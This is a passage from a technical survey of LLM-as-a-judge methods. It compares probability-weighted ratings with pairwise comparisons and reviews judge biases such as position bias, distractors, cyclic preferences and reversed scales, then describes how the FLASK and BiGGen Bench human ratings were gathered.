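Suppose a judge model prints a 4 for each of two answers. For the first answer, it gave a probability of 0.6 to 4 and 0.4 to 5, so the weighted score is $0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 5 = 4.4$. For the second, it gave 0.6 to 4 and 0.4 to 3, so the weighted score is 3.6. The printed scores tie, but the first answer's weighted score is 0.8 points higher. We need human labels to check whether such small preferences are usually right.

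The idea of averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability of giving each one, goes back to *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023). The paper reported that judges often gave nearly every text the same digit and wrote whole numbers even when asked for decimals. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling 20 scores per text. On SummEval summaries, weighting raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4.

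GPT-4's Kendall correlation fell from 0.446 to 0.418 with the finer scores. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the way that measure handles ties. Suppose, for example, that people order 100 pairs, and a judge gets 60 right, reverses 20 and ties 20. Its $\tau_b$ is $40/\sqrt{80 \times 100} \approx 0.447$. If finer scores break the ties and get 12 of those 20 pairs right, $\tau_b$ falls to $(72 - 28)/100 = 0.44$, even though the judge did better than chance on those pairs.

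### How much of the gap weighting closes

The most direct test is in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), which evaluates pairwise comparison and single ratings, each with and without the judge's probabilities. The judges were GPT-4o and the small open models Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B. They judged 1,132 pairs from MT-bench on which all the human voters agreed, and 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, a set of manually checked pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Single ratings ran from 1 to 9, and a tie counted as half right.

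Each judge compared the two answers in both orders. The ordinary method takes the likeliest verdict from each order and records a tie if they conflict. The alternative averages the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the two verdicts conflict, but the average of 0.65 favours A.

These are the accuracies for GPT-4o:

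| Benchmark | Reasoning first | Rating, likeliest | Rating, weighted | Comparing, likeliest | Comparing, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench | No | 80.5% | 83.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| MT-bench | Yes | 81.9% | 83.6% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | No | 84.0% | 88.0% | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| RewardBench | Yes | 85.1% | 87.4% | 88.4% | 88.6% |

Weighting by probability closed 39% to 70% of the gap between GPT-4o's ordinary ratings and its ordinary comparisons. When both formats used the probabilities, comparisons were still ahead by 1.2 to 3.7 points.

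Nearly all of the gain came from ties. When GPT-4o rated answers without reasoning, its printed ratings tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the weighted scores ordered 72% of those pairs correctly. A tie counts as half correct, so getting 72% on these pairs instead of 50% adds about 3.7 points, close to the observed gain of 4.0. On the other pairs, the printed ratings and the weighted scores were about equally accurate.

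Two weighted scores are almost never equal, so ties can't explain the remaining gap. That gap is better evidence than the 2023 figures that a strong judge can be more accurate when comparing answers than when rating them. But the prompts also differed. For example, only the comparison prompt told the judge to ignore answer length.

The small judges did not show the same gap. With weighting and no reasoning, the agreement between Llama's ratings and human annotators on MT-bench rose from 71.9% to 81.5%, above its best result of 80.0% when choosing between two answers. Weighted ratings also beat the best results from choosing for Mistral and Prometheus on both benchmarks. But seeing both answers could help small judges if they scored each one in the same prompt instead of naming a winner. Mistral reached 80.4% on MT-bench this way, compared with 74.0% for separate weighted ratings. Wang, Zhang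 and Choi recommend comparisons for large judges and weighted ratings for small ones.

How the probabilities were used made little difference. One alternative lowers an answer's score if the judge model gave low scores a substantial probability. Another calculates how often a score drawn at random from one answer's distribution would be higher than a score drawn from the other's. For GPT-4o, all such methods performed within about half a point of the weighted score.

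*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for probability-weighted scores over the judge's most likely score. It tested six open judge models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on several datasets with human labels. The weighted scores had a higher rank correlation with the labels in most of the 30 combinations of judge and dataset that gave usable results.

In *TrustJudge*, a simple weighted sum like G-Eval's reduced conflicts between a judge's ratings and its own comparisons almost as much as the 100-point method of Wang and colleagues. For Llama 3.1 70B, the conflict rate was 15.8% with the weighted sum and 14.9% with the 100-point method.

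### Reasoning before the score

Developers often ask a judge to explain its assessment before giving a score. This can make the weighted score less useful, because it depends on the one explanation the judge wrote. A judge whose probabilities were split between 3 and 5 may start writing about an answer's flaws and end up with almost all the probability on 3. Another explanation might have led to a 5, but the final probabilities no longer show that.

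Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning narrowed judges' rating distributions. On MT-bench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution averaged about 0.9 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.3 with it. Llama 3.1 8B's distributions also narrowed. Across the four judges, removing the reasoning raised the accuracy of ratings on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 points with weighted scores, but by only 1.4 points with the most likely score.

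The harm was mostly limited to the small judges. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's weighted ratings were 0.6 points better on RewardBench and 0.4 points worse on MT-bench. Small judges also needed reasoning to choose between two answers. Without it, Llama's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6%, even with averaged probabilities. The experiment used only one reasoning prompt per format and one explanation per judgment.

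Other results on reasoning are mixed. In *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, Chiang and Lee (2023) found that ChatGPT's ratings consistently correlated better with human ratings when it had to explain them. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter judge agreed more closely with human annotators when it gave its score before the explanation.

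The judge's instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o rate answers from BiGGen Bench, a benchmark with human ratings. When the prompt included a reference answer and a description of each score, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.666 with reasoning and 0.664 without. When it included neither, the figures were 0.487 and 0.422. Reasoning seems to add little unless the judge has to work out its own criteria.

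Weighting may improve models less if they were trained to reason at length, but the evidence is limited. Wang and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B with such training. Its ratings conflicted with its comparisons on 58.8% of pairs, about twice the rate of the ordinary model, and weighting reduced this only to 49.3%. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics damaged the model's ability to judge.

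### Latent judges

A judge's probabilities are one of several internal signals that can serve as a score. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, from September 2025, Girrbach and colleagues use the term "latent judges" for judge models whose scores come from such signals, and test three kinds of score:

- The weighted score, on a scale from 0 to 10.
- The probability of "yes" when the judge must say whether the answer is good.
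- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the judge's internal activations at the point where it is about to write its rating.

A probe needs examples of good and bad answers but not necessarily human labels. Girrbach and colleagues trained some probes on existing preference data and others on chat model answers, labelling those from strong models good and those from weak models bad.

They tested the methods on ten sets of answer pairs and seven sets of single ratings, labeled by people or GPT-4. They broke ties between ordinary printed scores at random. Each cell below shows average pairwise accuracy, then average Pearson correlation. The table includes only the probes trained on preference data.

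| Judge | Printed score, 1–10 | Weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78%, 0.63 | 82%, 0.64 | 74%, 0.52 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76%, 0.61 | 80%, 0.60 | 75%, 0.53 | – |
| Phi-4 | 74%, 0.59 | 80%, 0.59 | 76%, 0.52 | 80%, 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76%, 0.62 | 71%, 0.52 | 80%, 0.61 | – |
| Qwen3 32B | 75%, 0.55 | 57%, 0.16 | 80%, 0.52 | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 74%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.29 | 78%, 0.46 | 78%, 0.48 |
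| Prometheus 2 7B | 66%, 0.36 | 0%, – | 7%, 0.03 | 73%, 0.40 |

For the first three judges, weighting raised pairwise accuracy by 4 to 6 points but left the correlations almost unchanged. A difference of a tenth of a point is enough to break a tie, but it hardly affects a Pearson correlation. The probability of "yes" often correlated more weakly than the printed score because it was usually close to 0 or 1. Such extreme values can preserve the order of the answers, but they don't match evenly spaced ratings.

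The gains were smaller where the labels were human votes. On MT-bench, weighting raised the accuracy of the first three judges from 65% to 67% or 68%. Some of the overall gain may come from the prompts, since the judges had to write feedback before a printed score but not before a weighted one. Girrbach and colleagues didn't have the judges compare answers directly, so their results don't show how much these methods close the gap between single ratings and pairwise comparison.

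*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) extended this line of work to 41 judges and found that their internal states contained information about preferences missing from their verdicts. Reading those states did not help on every benchmark. To gauge where the method is likely to help, the paper proposes first checking how well answer length predicts the human label.

### When the next token is not the score

All of these readings work only if the judge is about to write a complete score or verdict. Prometheus, which was trained specifically as a judge, did not follow the new prompts, and its weighted scores were useless. A probe still reached 73%, because it doesn't depend on what the judge writes.

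Girrbach and colleagues attribute the Qwen judges' poor weighted scores to badly calibrated probabilities, but the cause may simply be how the models write numbers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 72B writes numbers one digit at a time, so that a weighted score would count 85 out of 100 as 8. On a scale from 0 to 10, the same error would turn a 10 into a 1. This would explain why all three Qwen judges did badly with weighted scores but well with "yes" or "no". It would also fit the slightly negative correlations, -0.06 and -0.11, between the two Qwen3 models' weighted scores and one set of human ratings. A scale that ends at 9 avoids the problem.

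Comparisons can fail in a similar way. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges did not begin their responses with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. A verdict read from the first token of these responses mostly favored the answer shown first. On these pairs, that verdict changed in 89.7% of cases when the answers swapped places, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish writing. Overall accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the error.

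### Access to probabilities and repeated sampling

Probes require access to a model's internal activations, which in practice limits them to open models. Weighted scores require only the probabilities, but many commercial services return only text, and others return only some of the probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a service that returns them for only the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for a scale from 1 to 9 but may leave out many of the scores on a 100-point scale.

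A developer who can't get the judge's probabilities can ask for the same rating several times and average the results, as G-Eval did with GPT-4. Yamauchi and colleagues compared the average of five sampled ratings with a single rating made by always choosing the most likely token. With a reference answer and score descriptions in the prompt, averaging raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.635 to 0.666 for GPT-4o and from 0.593 to 0.641 for Llama 3.1 70B. The average also did better than the median or the most frequent rating, which are usually whole numbers. They did not test pairwise comparison, so it is unclear how much averaging five ratings would narrow the gap between the two methods.

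If the judge writes a new explanation for each sample, repeated sampling averages over several lines of reasoning. It can therefore recover some of the spread in scores that is lost when the probabilities are read once, after a single explanation.

The number of samples a developer needs depends on how close the answers are. For the two answers with weighted scores of 4.4 and 3.6, one sampled rating each gives a tie 36% of the time, and five each give a tie 0.6% of the time. In both cases, the answer with the higher weighted score wins whenever there is no tie. If the scores were 4.4 and 4.3, with all the probability on 4 and 5, the developer would need about 180 ratings of each answer before the expected difference was twice its standard error.

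Explanations add to the number of tokens a judge model generates. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, a judgment took about 150 tokens when the explanation came first and 10 when the score came first. At those lengths, five ratings with explanations take about 750 tokens per answer, or 75 times as many as a single direct score.

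## Experiments that alter the answers, their order or the scale

A judge can agree with people on ordinary answers and still be easy to mislead. To test for this, researchers change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the tone of an answer, the order of two answers or the numbering of the scale, and count how often the verdict changes. A judge whose verdicts never change can still be wrong. Most of these experiments need no new human labels, so they cost little to run.

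### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether distractors, features of an answer that are irrelevant to the criterion being judged, affect comparisons more than ratings. The distractors were an assertive tone, wordiness and flattery. In one puzzle about bus passengers, a chat model answered that 15 people got on at the terminal. The assertive version called this number "indisputable", and the flattering version first thanked the user for an interesting problem. All versions kept the number 15, although the correct answer is 38.

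The judges were four open models from 2024: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 72B. They rated answers from 1 to 7, with scores weighted by probability. They also compared pairs of answers in both orders and could declare a tie.

On MT-bench, Tripathi and colleagues recorded which answer in each pair a judge preferred. Another model, o3-mini, then added a distractor to the losing answer without changing its facts or correcting its errors. The verdict counted as flipped if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

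| Distractor | Flips when comparing | Flips when rating |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordiness | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattery | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The large judges were no more stable than the small ones. The judges' average flip rates across the distractors ranged from 32% to 38% for comparisons and from 9% to 10% for ratings.

Tripathi and colleagues built a second dataset, IFEval-TweakSet, to test judges on pairs with a known correct verdict. Each of its 400 prompts contains three formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three rules and then rewrote it with a distractor. The judges had to assess only whether an answer followed the rules, so the correct verdict on each pair was a tie. Depending on the judge, single ratings tied in 85% to 93% of cases and pairwise comparisons in only 2% to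 7%.

### Whether stable ratings are accurate

Tripathi and colleagues conclude that ratings are more reliable, but a judge that gave every answer a 6 would also tie every pair and never reverse a preference. A coarse scale can hide a bias in the same way. Suppose a judge's unrounded scores for two answers are 4.4 and 4.2, and a confident tone adds 0.25 to the weaker one. The weaker answer now wins the comparison. If the judge instead rates each answer in whole numbers, both get a 4 with or without the confident tone, even though the bias is the same. On a whole-number scale, a losing answer has to gain at least two points to win.

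Weighted scores don't have this problem, because they reflect small changes. But two weighted scores are almost never equal, so Tripathi and colleagues presumably rounded them before counting ties. If they also used rounded scores to count flips, rounding explains part of the gap between 35% and 9%.

Pairs in which one answer is known to be worse provide better evidence. GPT-4 also wrote answers that broke one, two or three of the formatting rules, and then made these worse answers more assertive. Before this change, the two large judges usually identified the better answer in both comparisons and ratings. The assertive tone made their comparisons much less accurate, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, but their ratings stayed about as accurate as before. An insensitive rating scale can't explain this difference, because it would also have failed to separate the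 answers before the tone was changed.

This test covers only one distractor and one kind of criterion. A judge can check formatting rules without seeing another answer, so ratings may have less of an advantage for criteria such as helpfulness.

The rewriting may also have changed more than the tone. In one published example, the prompt asks about Arctic weather and forbids the words "yes" and "no". The assertive version says the Arctic "is no place for the faint of heart", which breaks the rule, so a judge would have been wrong to give both versions the same rating. The MT-bench experiment included no neutral rewrite as a control, so some flips may reflect better writing by o3-mini, a much stronger model than most of those whose answers it edited.

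The flip rates also don't measure agreement with human annotators. If people prefer confident answers too, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* may have preferred longer ones, a judge that imitates people well should change its verdict. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models as judges because these models had written or edited the texts, showed a strong position bias and didn't provide the necessary probabilities.

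One of their own results shows that stable ratings are not necessarily accurate. They used Llama 3.3 70B as a judge to rank six chat models from 2023, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. These models rose sharply in the ranking when the judge compared answers in pairs and moved less when it rated them individually. But the ratings of the unaltered answers had placed GPT-4, the strongest of the six, among the bottom three.

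### Worse answers that look better

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) make a related argument with human labels. They used the 319 pairs of LLMBar-Adversarial, in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the prompt. One prompt asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The better answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the worse one lists many applications. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the list when it compared the two.

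| Judge (2023 and 2024) | Comparing | Rating | Comparing after separate analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 87.8% | 86.2% |

The ratings used probability weighting, so ties had almost no effect. All four judges were more accurate when they rated the answers than when they compared them, but the advantage shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy in comparisons was well below the 50% expected by chance, which means it favored the misleading answers. It did not favor them when rating, but its accuracy was barely better than chance.

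On ordinary MT-bench answers, the same four judges agreed with people more often when comparing than when rating, so ratings had the advantage only on misleading answers. In the 2026 test by Kejian Shi, Yixin Liu and colleagues, ratings also did slightly better than comparisons on LLMBar-Adversarial for open models, but only about as well for GPT-4o.

Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that a judge had written before picking the wrong answer. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaw in the answer it went on to choose but gave it too little weight. This led them to develop PrePair, which first analyzes each answer separately. The last column of the table shows the results. For GPT-4o, the gain was only 0.3 points.

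More recent judges have other weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports bias tests on seven ordinary judge models from 2024 and 2026 and on eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. Some tests added a fake citation, a claim that most people prefer one answer, or the name of a famous chat model. All judges compared answers, so the experiment can't show whether ratings would have been more robust.

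Lukassen and colleagues also sent each original prompt twice to separate bias from random variation. For example, if a judge changes 12% of its verdicts after an alteration and 4% when the original prompt is repeated, the alteration accounts for 8 percentage points. Tripathi and colleagues did not report how often verdicts changed on repetition.

Each decision model was biased in three to eight of twelve tests and was more biased than the ordinary judges from 2026. An emotional tone had the largest effect. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, so a distractor can also make a judge reject an answer.

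Rating answers separately doesn't protect against every distractor. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the correct answer was also in English, which suggests that they favoured English answers. Zhou and colleagues cite several studies in which judges also gave lower ratings to answers in less widely used languages. A feature that changes how good a single answer seems can affect both formats. Only the part of a bias that comes from the contrast between two answers is specific to comparisons.

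### Position bias

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their content, so any effect on the verdict is an error. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question of MT-bench twice, which gave 80 pairs of very similar answers. As a judge, GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs. It favoured whichever answer came first in 30% and whichever came second in 5%. Claude v1 was consistent in only 24% and favoured whichever answer came first in 75%.

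This was a hard test, because even people could not always tell the answers apart. Current judges do much better on pairs with a clearer winner. In 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on 439 pairs from datasets that already labelled one answer as preferred. The judges hardly ever changed their verdicts after a swap.

Other recent measurements are less reassuring. In the table below, the GPT-5.2 figures come from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), the figures for answers with advertising come from *LLMAdBench* (2026), and the last two rows come from *mimeo* (2026), which tested ways of giving AI agents expert knowledge.

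| Judge | Material | Verdicts that changed after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Near-identical chat answers | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | Long texts, two datasets | 46% and 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Answers with advertising | 20–47%, depending on the criterion |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Answers with advertising | 12–38%, depending on the criterion |
| Claude Opus 5 | Two experiments, two criteria each | 12–46% |
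| GPT-5.6 Terra Pro | Two experiments, two criteria each | 21–46% |

The last four rows allow ties, so a change from a win to a tie also counts, though it is milder than a reversal. Some of the changes may also be random, since a judge can change its verdict even when the order stays the same.

A judge can depend heavily on order without favouring either position overall. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges MT-bench pairs in both orders and measured how far the first-shown answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.4 and GPT-5.4 at 8.3. However, a judge that picked the first answer in both orders for 30% of pairs and the second in both orders for another 30% would have a difference of zero, although order decided its verdicts on 60%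 of pairs. Claude Opus 4.6's low figure is therefore compatible with its many changed verdicts on answers with advertising.

The direction of the bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries in both orders, and its verdict depended on the order in 908 cases. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. A developer who knows only the 2023 results might expect a bias toward the first.

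Developers cannot detect position bias by repeating a comparison in the same order. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of all the judges, yet both reproduced their verdicts with a reliability above 0.95. Comparing identical answers doesn't reveal the bias either. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges called every identical pair a tie in both orders, but the order affected their verdicts when one of the two answers displayed citations.

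### Cyclic preferences

If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits its verdicts. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on AlpacaEval, a set of varied user instructions. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged answers from several groups of three chat models. Xu and colleagues gave the judges each pair twice in each order and averaged the resulting probabilities.

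| The three chat models | Cycles, GPT-4 Turbo | Cycles, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| A clear gap, then two similar models | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two similar models, then a clear gap | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each of the three comparisons would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5 Turbo was close to that rate in every group. GPT-4 Turbo produced far fewer cycles, mostly when the chat models were similar. In a smaller test by Tripathi and colleagues, Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 10.8% of sets of three answers and Llama 3 70B on 7.6%.

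Position bias contributes to cycles. GPT-4 Turbo produced more cycles on prompts where swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of its three verdicts, but it still produced some where all three verdicts stayed the same. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs. It might, for instance, prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for detail.

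Most cycles disappear in averages over many prompts. Among 20 chat models, Xu and colleagues found no three whose overall win rates formed a cycle, but they did find smaller inconsistencies. GPT-4 Turbo, which was also one of the chat models, won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. From these rates, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

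Xu and colleagues leave open whether preferences derived from ratings can also form cycles. Such preferences can't form cycles if each answer has the same score in every pair, as it usually does, but they could if the judge rated an answer again for each pair.

### Reversed scales

Ratings have their own weakness, because the judge has to turn its opinion into a number. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Chanwoo Kim, Doyun Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the rubric's descriptions but reversing the numbers, so that the description of an excellent answer stood beside 1 instead of 5. They then converted each score $s$ back to the original scale with $6 - s$. A judge that follows the descriptions should get the same converted score as it gave on the original scale.

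Judges' ratings also vary when nothing is changed, so the researchers had the judges rate every answer a second time on the ordinary scale. The table shows the results for six of the seven judges on BiGGen Bench, where each prompt has its own rubric.

| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score on the reversed scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 94.2% | 70.0% | 24.2 points |
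| Gemma 4 31B | 97.0% | 84.7% | 12.3 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 86.5% | 81.2% | 5.3 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83.2% | 78.8% | 4.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.2% | 85.0% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.8% | 80.0% | 0.8 points |

Reversing the scale affected Gemma more than GPT-5.4. The two look equally robust when judged only by their ratings on the reversed scale, but Gemma's repeated ratings were much more consistent to begin with. Across five benchmarks, reversing the scale lowered agreement beyond ordinary variation in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, though not always by a statistically clear margin.

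A changed score doesn't necessarily change which answer wins, since both answers' scores may move in the same direction. On MT-bench, which uses a ten-point scale, GPT-5.4 repeated its exact score 74% of the time on the ordinary scale but only 59% after the scale was reversed. Its preferences matched the human votes 79.6% of the time with ordinary ratings and 79.4% when ratings from both scale directions were averaged. Scale direction therefore matters more to developers who need the score itself, for instance to check that an answer reaches a 4, than to those who only want to know which answer is better.

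On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o mini's two rankings of the chat models had a Kendall correlation of only 0.29. The two rankings were identical for five of the seven judges.

Rating each answer separately avoids bias from the order of the two answers, but the positions of the options on the rating scale can also affect the result. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) found such effects when models chose a level on an ordered scale, and none of the corrections it tested eliminated them.

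### Changes of judge or prompt

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues warned that ratings would probably shift more than comparisons if the judge model changed, although they did not measure this. Ratings can shift because one judge may be more lenient than another. Suppose a developer's old judge gave last year's chat model an average of 7.2 out of 10, and a new judge gives this year's model 6.8. The new model may be worse, or the new judge may be stricter. A comparison avoids this problem because the same judge sees both answers. The developer can also avoid it by having the new judge rate the old answers, which requires one extra rating per answer.

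Changing the prompt can affect the results as much as changing the judge, and sometimes more. In the counterspeech experiment, a prompt with a list of evaluation steps led several judges to give every reply the same score, a problem that correcting for leniency cannot fix. The tests on LLMBar-Adversarial showed that the accuracy of pairwise comparisons also depends on the prompt.

Judges aren't interchangeable in pairwise comparisons either. The five judges in Han and Kim's experiment compared the same answers but ranked the chat models very differently. Differences in taste, but not in leniency, can explain this.

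### What the usual corrections remove

Judging each pair in both orders removes the advantage of being shown first or second from the overall result. Counting contradictory verdicts as ties loses little information. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges compared answers with known correct labels. Their original verdicts were right for 60% to 69% of the pairs where they chose the same answer after the order was swapped, but for only 47% to 51% of the pairs where they didn't, which is no better than chance.

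This rule can produce a very large number of ties, though. When *WARP* (2026) applied it, 46% to 71% of the results for three judges were ties. Averaging the judge's probabilities from both orders avoids such ties. Researchers can also estimate the effect of order as an extra term in the Bradley-Terry model, an approach that *DIAL* (2026) combines with a small number of human comparisons.

Showing each pair once in random order takes half as many judgements as showing it in both orders. Over many pairs, each model's answers appear first about equally often, but individual verdicts remain biased by position. For GPT-4 Turbo, averaging the verdicts from both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) than using a random order. Judging both orders does not remove random variation, however. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that verdicts varied even when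 the judge, the pair and the order stayed the same, most of all when the answers were nearly equal. Repeating the judgements reduces this variation.

Swapping the order of the answers does not remove distractors such as an assertive tone, which is the same in either position. Tripathi and colleagues averaged the results from both orders and still found flips in 35% of comparisons. PrePair and reference answers work better against misleading answers, because both make the judge assess each answer against the task before or while it compares them. They help less with judges that are already hard to mislead.

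For ratings, the usual remedies are probability weighting, which breaks ties, and averaging, which reduces noise. Chanwoo Kim and colleagues averaged ratings from the ordinary scale and a reversed one. This raised the rank correlation with human ratings on BiGGen Bench for all seven judges, by up to 0.04. But for the four open judges, averaging two ratings on the ordinary scale worked at least as well, so the gain probably came from having two ratings rather than from cancelling a bias. Using the same judge and prompt for every answer removes differences in leniency between judges. None of these steps removes a judge's preference for a language or tone that makes an answer seem better even when it is rated alone.

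## Pearson correlation on FLASK and BiGGen Bench

Developers who release a judge model usually publish two tables. One gives the model's accuracy on pairs of answers, and the other ranks judges by the Pearson correlation between their single ratings and those of people or a stronger model. Many of the human ratings for such tables come from FLASK and BiGGen Bench, two benchmarks that Seungone Kim, first author of *Prometheus 2*, helped create.

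### Who rated the answers in FLASK

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *FLASK*, wanted to replace the single overall score with scores for separate skills. They collected 1,740 prompts with reference answers from 122 existing datasets and defined 12 skills:

- logical robustness, correctness and efficiency
- factuality and common sense
- comprehension, insightfulness, completeness and metacognition (awareness of what the model can't do)
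- readability, conciseness and harmlessness

Each skill has its own rubric, which describes the scores from 1 to 5. GPT-4 chose the three most relevant skills for each prompt, and human annotators accepted 95% of its choices in a random sample of 200 prompts.

The human ratings come from the same 200 prompts. Ten students at the South Korean university KAIST, from subjects including computer science, economics and chemistry, rated answers by GPT-3.5, Bard, Vicuna 13B and Alpaca 13B without knowing which model wrote each answer. Three students rated each answer on the chosen skills, using the rubrics and the reference answer. This gives 800 answers and up to 2,400 combinations of an answer and a skill. For the other 1,540 prompts, all published scores come from judge models, mainly GPT-4. A human annotator took about four minutes and cost $1.30 per prompt, while GPT-4 took two seconds and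 cost $0.06.

### From raw scores to a coefficient

In an invented example, a prompt asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, and its three skills are factuality, completeness and conciseness. Three people and a judge model rate two answers:

| Answer and skill | Three raters | Their average | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, factuality | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 5 |
| A, completeness | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 4 |
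| A, conciseness | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 4 |
| B, factuality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B, completeness | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B, conciseness | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 5 |

The raters' averages have a mean of 3 and the judge's scores a mean of 4. The products of the deviations add up to 5. The squared deviations add up to 10 for the raters and 6 for the judge, so the Pearson correlation is $5/\sqrt{60} \approx 0.65$.

In 2024, Kim and colleagues published a correlation of 0.679 for GPT-4, which summarizes a much longer list of this kind. They gave GPT-4 the rubric and the reference answer for each item, ran the ratings three times and averaged the results. They describe the data as 2,000 responses. If they used the original 800 answers, each "response" must be a rating of one answer on one skill.

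With 2,000 independent ratings, a correlation of about 0.55 would have a standard error of about 0.015. The true uncertainty is larger because many ratings are of the same prompt or even the same answer. A gap of 0.02 between two judges is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

The overall figure also covers very different skills. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, GPT-4's correlation with the students was 0.90 for logical correctness but only 0.22 for readability. The students also hardly agreed with one another on readability. The mean correlation across the 12 skills is 0.67, compared with 0.73 when all skills are taken together.

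### A rubric for every prompt

In *The BIGGEN BENCH*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2025) gave each of their 765 prompts its own rubric from 1 to 5. The prompts cover 77 tasks in nine areas, such as reasoning, planning, safety and tool use. For one prompt, the criterion is whether the answer predicts that Emma will remind Max of his own experience to talk him out of breaking a castle.

Eighteen coauthors and native speakers of ten languages wrote about half of the prompts, reference answers and rubrics by hand. GPT-4 drafted the other half from these examples. The coauthors then checked material they had not written, revised weak items and removed five.

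Human annotators who had passed a qualification stage rated 3,236 answers for BiGGen Bench. The answers came from four language models for most prompts and from six for the multilingual ones. But judge models produced the benchmark's results for 103 language models. GPT-4 Turbo alone rated 78,795 answers, about 24 times as many as the annotators did.

The table shows how closely the judges' ratings matched the human ratings. "Grounding" means keeping to the information and instructions in the prompt, and "theory of mind" means working out what other people believe or feel.

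| Judge (2023 and 2024) | Average correlation | Grounding | Theory of mind | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 0.623 | 0.718 | 0.478 | 0.551 |
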